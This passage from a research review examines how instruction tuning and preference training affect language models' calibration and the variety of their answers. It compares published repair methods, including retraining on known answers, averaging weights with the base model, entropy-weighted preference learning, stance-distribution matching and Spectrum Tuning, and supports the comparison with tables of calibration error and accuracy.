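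Tuning largely preserved general abilities. On eight sets of questions that test knowledge and other general skills, again with examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. Tuned models can still use examples to identify what a task requires, but they are worse at using examples whose pattern differs from their default predictions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may make these defaults too strong for a few examples to override, but they didn't test this.

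They also measured how well calibrated the models' predictions were on five multiple-choice tasks about opinions, chatbot preferences, flight choices and a number game. The results are averages over the five tasks.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Tasks on which tuning worsened ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 | 1 of 5 |

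A fall in accuracy doesn't explain the damage to Gemma and Qwen. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its ECE from 0.015 to 0.223. Llama's result shows that tuning doesn't always do such damage. Tuning also harmed Llama's calibration on MMLU less than it harmed that of the smaller Gemma and Qwen models.

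The number game is the closest of these tasks to a test of factual hypotheses. People see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge whether another number fits, and the model predicts a person's judgments. After tuning, Gemma was slightly more accurate (65.6%, up from 64.3%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.029 to 0.163. Miscalibration can therefore extend beyond questions of value. The study compares only base models with finished assistants, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from preference training.

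SFT alone can weaken a model's response to information that contradicts what it has memorised. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and Pythia models during instruction tuning with prompts that contradicted memorised facts. The models' reliance on the prompt rose at first, as expected, and then fell as training continued. Ignoring the prompt is sometimes right, because prompts can contain false claims, but it would be a serious fault if a model reading a patient's notes overlooked a test result because it didn't fit the usual diagnosis.

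### Rare diagnoses and unlikely explanations

Researchers have studied value-laden views far more than minority hypotheses about facts. Few of the factual tests include base models, and even fewer measure calibration. The Olmo 3 results on TruthfulQA are among the most direct evidence about sampling. In those results, DPO lowered the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct.

The largest study of scientific hypotheses is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted research questions from 121,640 preprints, had 26 models propose hypotheses, and counted how often the models predicted no effect. In one example, the human authors expected that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their hostility towards the other party. GPT-4o and o3 both predicted that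 it would.

Human authors proposed a hypothesis of this kind in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in under 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to the scientific literature, which favours positive findings and which models learn from before any tuning.

They also compared three base models with their tuned versions. Tuning reduced the number of no-effect hypotheses by 71% in Qwen3 4B and by 91% in Ministral 3B, but increased it by 3% in OLMo 3 7B. Such hypotheses are so rare that these percentages may rest on few cases. The study doesn't measure calibration, because the researchers didn't check which hypotheses were true. A model could assign "no effect" a fairly high probability and still never propose it, since each model had to give only as many hypotheses as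 the authors had.

Hypotheses can be varied overall even when one kind is rare. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as those from human authors, although the models rarely predicted the absence of an effect. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), however, twelve frontier models read papers and proposed hypotheses to extend them, and the proposals were very similar across models. Neither result shows whether tuning reduced the variety.

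Medical benchmarks mostly measure whether a model names a rare disease. In *MoBayes* (2026), GPT-5.4 diagnosed simulated patients with 49 diseases, and its accuracy dropped sharply on the rarest third. The study attributes this to how rarely these diseases appear in the model's training text, but even a perfectly calibrated model can show such a drop. If asthma is the best guess for every patient with the two-month cough, a model that always chooses it is right for 70% of them but misses every case of whooping cough. Low accuracy on a rare disease therefore doesn't show that the model gave it too low a probability.

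Lists avoid this problem, because a model can include a disease without ranking it first. Even so, *MIMIC-RD* (2026) found that current tuned models performed badly at listing rare diseases as possible diagnoses when tested on the records of 145 real patients. Supplying rare candidates can help. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), the correct disease was more likely to appear in the top five when a small specialised model suggested rare diseases and a general model such as GPT-4o weighed them against common ones. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4o had to suggest the rare candidates itself. Some of the failure therefore comes from not generating the disease as a candidate, rather than from weighing it and ruling it out. None of these medical studies tested base models.

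Tuned models usually still rank likely events above unlikely ones. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) compared the probabilities that base and tuned models gave to sentences describing plausible and implausible events. Tuning generally didn't change how well these probabilities separated the two, though it sometimes made the separation worse. Because this test measures only the order, a model can pass it and still give an unlikely event far too little probability.

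In forecasting, it matters whether a model gives an unlikely event a small probability or none. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with rewards based on what happened, not on preferences. One version sometimes gave a probability of exactly 0 to events that were merely unlikely, such as Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, even after its reasoning had called the chance "almost zero". For an event with a 2% chance, forecasting 0 instead of 2% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, but under log loss the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

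### Preference training can make unlikely outcomes too likely

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model gave unlikely outcomes too much weight after training on comparisons. Theirs is the only one of these factual tests that checked a model against known probabilities both before and after such training. The researchers simulated a robot arm pushing a cube past another object, with twelve possible outcomes for each push, such as reaching the target or falling off the table. They simulated every push under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, including friction, so they knew how often each outcome occurred.

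The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, until its probabilities were accurate. Then they trained it on comparisons. A judge picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened, and a Bradley–Terry loss raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Before the comparison training, the model put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred in simulations of a given push. Afterwards, it put 39% on them in one run and 43% in another. The outcome it rated most likely still matched the true one about as often as before. In one case, the true chance of an accident was 20% and the model's estimate was 37%.

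This happens because an outcome can win comparisons without ever occurring. Suppose a cube stops either 0 cm or 10 cm from the target, each half the time, and the guess closer to the actual distance wins each comparison. "4 cm" beats "0 cm" whenever the cube stops at 10 cm, and beats "10 cm" whenever it stops at 0 cm, so it wins half of its comparisons with each. "0 cm" and "10 cm" also beat each other equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gives each of the three distances a probability of one third, even though the cube never stops at 4 cm.

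More comparisons didn't correct the error, because the loss favours this distorted distribution. When the researchers used the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for how the judge decided, the model put at most 0.6% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred.

Shi and colleagues tested one small model on one simulated task, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their judge also rewarded closeness to a known outcome, while people who rate chatbot replies reward many other qualities. With ordinary ratings and a weak penalty, a hypothesis that raters like less tends to lose probability instead. Neither the judge's comparisons nor people's ratings record how often a hypothesis is true, so neither trains the model to keep assigning 10% probability to a diagnosis that is correct 10% of the time.

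## Can training keep the benefits of tuning without losing calibrated spread?

Developers can add training that rewards a model for accurate probabilities. If the model regains its calibration and stays as useful as before, the loss came from particular training methods and is not an unavoidable result of tuning. Rewarding accurate stated confidence has already made that confidence better calibrated without making models less useful, but it doesn't restore any spread in the answers. Other methods change the model's probabilities directly.

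Some repairs aim for accuracy, some for matching how people's opinions divide, and some for covering the valid answers to an open question.

### Retraining on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues aim at accuracy. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning takes a model that has finished preference training and gives it a short round of SFT on multiple-choice questions. The loss on each question is

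L = −ln π(correct letter | question)

This is the log loss of next-token training, applied only to the answer letter.

The researchers trained four tuned models on 3,000 questions from three sets, including MMLU. They tested the models on other questions from the same sets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training. The table gives the ECE of the top letter and compares the repair with adjusting a single temperature.

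| Model | Same sets: before | Temperature | Retrained | ARC: before | Temperature | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the familiar sets, ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points, so a tuned model can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. On ARC, though, adjusting a single temperature worked as well as retraining for Tulu and better for Vicuna, so part of the improvement in calibration may just come from lowering confidence across the board. Training on answer letters doesn't guarantee good calibration, since it made a model overconfident in the experiment with duplicate questions.

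Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model must lose accuracy to become perfectly calibrated. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below it, in the calibratable regime, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error has to remain. They also derive an upper bound on the ECE of well-trained models, which is twice the distance between a model's accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, the ECE is at most 0.2 for a model with either 50% or 70% accuracy, but only the model with 50% accuracy can reach 0.

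To push models past the threshold, the researchers also trained them to predict the text of the questions. This raised Tulu's accuracy on the familiar sets from 62% to 83%. They then added a calibration term to the loss, and repeated these steps throughout training:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's top confidence.
2. Compute the model's accuracy in each bin.
3. Make that accuracy the target probability for the top letter, and adjust the other letters to fit.
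4. Train on the SFT loss plus the squared distance from these targets.

If the model is right on 70% of the questions where it is 90% to 100% sure, its target for those questions becomes 70%. This version had ECEs of 0.05 to 0.10. Both parts of the loss are necessary, because with the calibration term alone the model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. The large gain in accuracy didn't carry over to ARC, where the two versions of each model differed by at most 1.4 points.

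The threshold doesn't show that accuracy and calibration conflict in principle. The proofs behind the bounds assume that a model can produce any set of probabilities. Such a model could be both perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible by giving every answer its true chance of being right, so under that assumption no model could be above the threshold. Any real conflict must come from the limits of what a particular network learns. Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies for a given network.

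Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested whether the training objective matters when the data stay the same. They trained separate copies of a tuned model, Qwen3-4B, on seven benchmarks using SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence from the answer options. For other questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

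| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT and DPO reached similar accuracy, but only SFT repaired the calibration. SFT also raised AUROC, so it did more than lower the model's confidence uniformly. The starting model was already overconfident, and DPO reduced its expected calibration error, mostly because accuracy rose, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO makes calibration worse.

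For questions that need a written solution, Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct solutions. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it from 92.5% to 94.6%.

The repaired confidence was also more useful for deciding when to look up documents. In a test on trivia questions, the model did so whenever its confidence was below a threshold. The SFT model gained 95% of the possible improvement while looking up documents for 58% of the questions. The starting model's confidence was so concentrated at the extremes that moving the threshold from 10% to 90% only raised the share of lookups from 25% to 31%. All these tests used the same seven benchmarks as the training, so they don't show whether the repair extends to new subjects.

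### Moving partway back to the base model

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, repaired models without any further training. They averaged each weight in the tuned model with the same weight in its base model:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_tuned

A λ of 0 gives the base model and a λ of 1 gives the tuned one. For its main results, the paper uses a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but both methods give similar results. The table shows scores for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic text.

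| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Follows instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.13 | 26.6% | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

The halfway model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the base or the tuned model, and its ECE was half the tuned model's. Hu and colleagues conclude that calibration and capability don't strictly trade off. That holds for multiple-choice knowledge, but the halfway model's instruction-following rate was 30 points lower than the tuned model's. Its ECE was still more than ten times the base model's.

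A λ of 0.9 kept nearly all the instruction-following and cut ECE by about a fifth. The reduction was larger in Llama 3.1 8B, where ECE on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 0.198 to 0.074 with no loss of accuracy. So some of the overconfidence can be removed without losing the abilities that tuning added.

Safety training was more fragile. At a λ of 0.9, Gemma had already lost about two-thirds of its ToxiGen improvement from tuning. Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as its base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures for Qwen2.5 7B don't quite support this, since the base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen and the merged versions all scored between 57.8 and 59.3.

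The success of averaging is limited evidence about what information the tuned model retains, because the method puts base weights back in and the recovered calibration could come from them. It does show that the two sets of weights are still compatible enough after tuning for the model's old and new abilities to work together when they are combined. Hu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that tuning moves a model into a narrow region of weights where it is overconfident, and that averaging moves it back towards a broader one.

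Averaging also slightly improved predictions of how human answers are distributed. On SimBench, which tests this, the best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model.

### Changing the objective of preference training

Instead of repairing a finished model, Slocum and colleagues change the KL penalty that RLHF and DPO use. The penalty combines two quantities:

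KL(π‖π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's responses, here in natural logarithms. H(π, π₀), the cross-entropy, is −Σ π(y) ln π₀(y), which is large when the model gives responses that the starting model finds improbable. Ordinary training multiplies both by β, so weakening the pull towards the starting model also weakens the protection of variety. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α:

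J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

The optimum is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α), which reduces to the ordinary result when α equals β. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the trained model's odds of A are the starting odds raised to the power β/α, times 1.5^(1/α). The table shows the probability of A when β is 0.1.

| α | Starting model gives A 50% | Starting model gives A 10% |
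|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 71.7% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 54.6% |

The target here is the raters' split rather than accuracy. With α at 1, the model nearly reproduces that split even from a very uneven start, while ordinary training with β at 1 leaves A at only 14% from the same start.

The new optimum is the ordinary one with a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses. For a one-letter reply, this is the same as the usual token-by-token temperature. Slocum and colleagues found that raising α reduced a Mistral 7B model's calibration error on MMLU and TruthfulQA, eventually below that of the SFT model it started from, while accuracy stayed close to DPO's. But in theory an ordinary temperature adjustment could do the same for answer letters.

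The method helps more with longer text. In chat, the researchers paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. Their method gave a better combination of the two than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings. In six, it also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens. On school maths problems that usually took an ordinary Mistral model more than 64 attempts to solve, it beat DPO by 10% after 128 attempts, and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. On easier problems, plain DPO did best.

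Quality still fell when α was high. Setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 applies a temperature of 10 to whole responses. A sentence that is ten billion times as likely as a piece of gibberish under the starting model then becomes only ten times as likely, before the reward is counted. Slocum and colleagues found the best results well short of an exact match with the raters' split.

Stance-distribution matching, from Dierking and colleagues, lets the developer choose the division of views instead of taking it from the raters. Write q for the chosen distribution, p for how often the model expresses each view, and κ for the strength of a new penalty. Training maximises the ordinary RLHF objective minus κ KL(p‖q). At the optimum,

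p ∝ p_RLHF^(1−w) × q^w, where w = κ/(κ + β)

Here p_RLHF is the distribution of views that ordinary training would produce. Suppose it gives view A a probability of 98.3%, the developer wants 60%, and β is 0.1. The trained model then expresses A 90% of the time if κ is 0.1, and 68% if κ is 0.9. Dierking and colleagues prove that the penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among responses that express the same view, the relative proportions are the same as under ordinary RLHF, so training can still favour clear and helpful ones.

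A language model first judges whether a prompt raises the chosen issue. The model being trained writes eight responses, and a judge places each on a scale from 1 to 7 between two opposite views. A running count gives each position's share of roughly the last 256 judged responses. Each response then gets a bonus of ln(target share / recent share) for its position. If a position should make up 25% of responses and has recently made up 10%, the bonus is 0.92. If the shares are reversed, the bonus is -0.92.

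Dierking and colleagues tried this in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each time rewarding one side of one cultural dimension and setting a target distribution for another. In the first run, the rewarded side's share rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67, but the two goals partly conflicted because many questions about individualism also raised the rewarded issue. For both runs, they compared the final model with the starting one, not with a model trained on the same reward without a target.

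The running count also pools all the relevant prompts, so a model can meet a 50/50 target without varying its answer to any one question, by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural for an assistant, but meeting it doesn't restore the link between a model's doubt and how much its answers to a question vary.

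### Training on many valid answers

Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues, trains a base model to match distributions instead of giving it the usual assistant training. Each training example describes a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers or drawing numbers from a hidden distribution, and then gives a series of answers from that source in random order. The model learns to predict each answer, with log loss applied only to the answers and not to the description or the questions. Training uses each example only once, which limits memorisation.

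When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it minimizes expected loss by matching the source's distribution. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones to narrow its prediction. A fifth of the examples have no description, so the model has to rely on the answers alone.

The researchers tested the result on tasks from sources that weren't in the training data. The table shows averages over Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The first column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used earlier) from target distributions such as survey answers and random draws. The second is the number of different valid answers among 100 replies to an open task.

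| Version | Divergence from target | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary tuned model | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 |

Without examples, base models often didn't do the task, so they gave few valid answers. Ordinary tuned models usually gave valid answers but repeated them. Spectrum Tuning improved on both kinds of model.

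The last row is the most direct evidence on whether the loss is permanent. After the extra training, the tuned models matched the target distributions as well as the base models did. The tuned models could therefore still learn to match human distributions on unfamiliar tasks, without having any base weights restored. The extra training may have taught some of that ability instead of uncovering it. But about 39,000 examples were enough, which makes it unlikely that ordinary tuning had erased most of what the models knew about how people's answers vary.

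Calibration also improved on the five tasks where the tuned Gemma and Qwen models had been poorly calibrated. After Spectrum Tuning from the base model, the average ECE was about 0.03 in all three families, slightly better than in the base models.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) aims only at coverage. It trains a model to answer each prompt under six numbered roles, with instructions as short as "You are role 3". Each answer earns a reward for quality, plus a bonus for how much its meaning differs from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets the bonus only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without a role in the prompt, the model behaves like an ordinary assistant.

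The trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different answers when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, up from 18 before training. The average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48 on open-ended chat prompts, but only from 0.16 to 0.18 on a task about proposing future research papers, where quality fell slightly.

This variety does not reflect how likely each answer is. In the cough example, the bonus would encourage one role to say asthma, another reflux and another whooping cough, so a diagnosis with a 10% chance could appear as often as one with a 70% chance.

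### What the repairs cost

The repairs differ in what they require and in who decides what the model's probabilities should match.

| Repair | Target | Requires | Who or what sets the target | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on known answers | Accuracy | Labelled questions | The correct answers | 8B |
| Averaging weights | Accuracy, partly | The base model's weights | The base model | 27B |
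| Separate entropy weight | Raters' shares | Preference data | The raters | 7B |
| Stance-distribution matching | A chosen mix of views | A language model as judge | The developer | 8B |
| Spectrum Tuning | Human distributions and coverage | Many answers from each source | The data | 14B |
| Numbered roles | Coverage | A reward model | The quality threshold | 9B |

Retraining on known answers did the least harm to chat. When GPT-4 compared replies from Xiao and colleagues' models before and after this retraining, it preferred the retrained model 46% to 62% of the time. But they tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions and left free text to future work. The models may have kept their chat quality because their longer answers barely changed, in which case any overconfidence in those answers would remain.

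Spectrum Tuning keeps fewer of the benefits of tuning. The resulting models do about as well as their base models on general tests, and usually worse than ordinary assistants. They also often fail to follow specific instructions, such as a request to answer in five words.

The numbered-role method seems to avoid this cost, since Qwen3-8B's average score on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Some of that gain may come from formatting. In the same tests, a Llama model without this training scored 16% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests many of its answers weren't in a format the scoring accepted. When Qwen could reason before answering, the gain was only one point.

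Choosing the target is hardest for opinions. The right answer to a medical question doesn't depend on the developer, but a 50/50 split on individualism is the developer's choice, and another developer could use the same method with a 90/10 split. Taking the split from raters instead leaves the decision to whoever happened to rate the data.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 27 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that averaging improved accuracy more in larger Gemma models, by over 4 points compared with the tuned versions at 12 and 27 billion parameters. This trend is encouraging, but it is in accuracy, not calibration. Users of closed models can't average the weights because they don't have access to either set.

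Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single reply and covering a whole distribution might be too different for one model to do both well. If so, developers might keep a separate model for each purpose, or combine the two when generating a reply. The numbered roles follow the same idea but need only one set of weights, because a line in the prompt switches between them.
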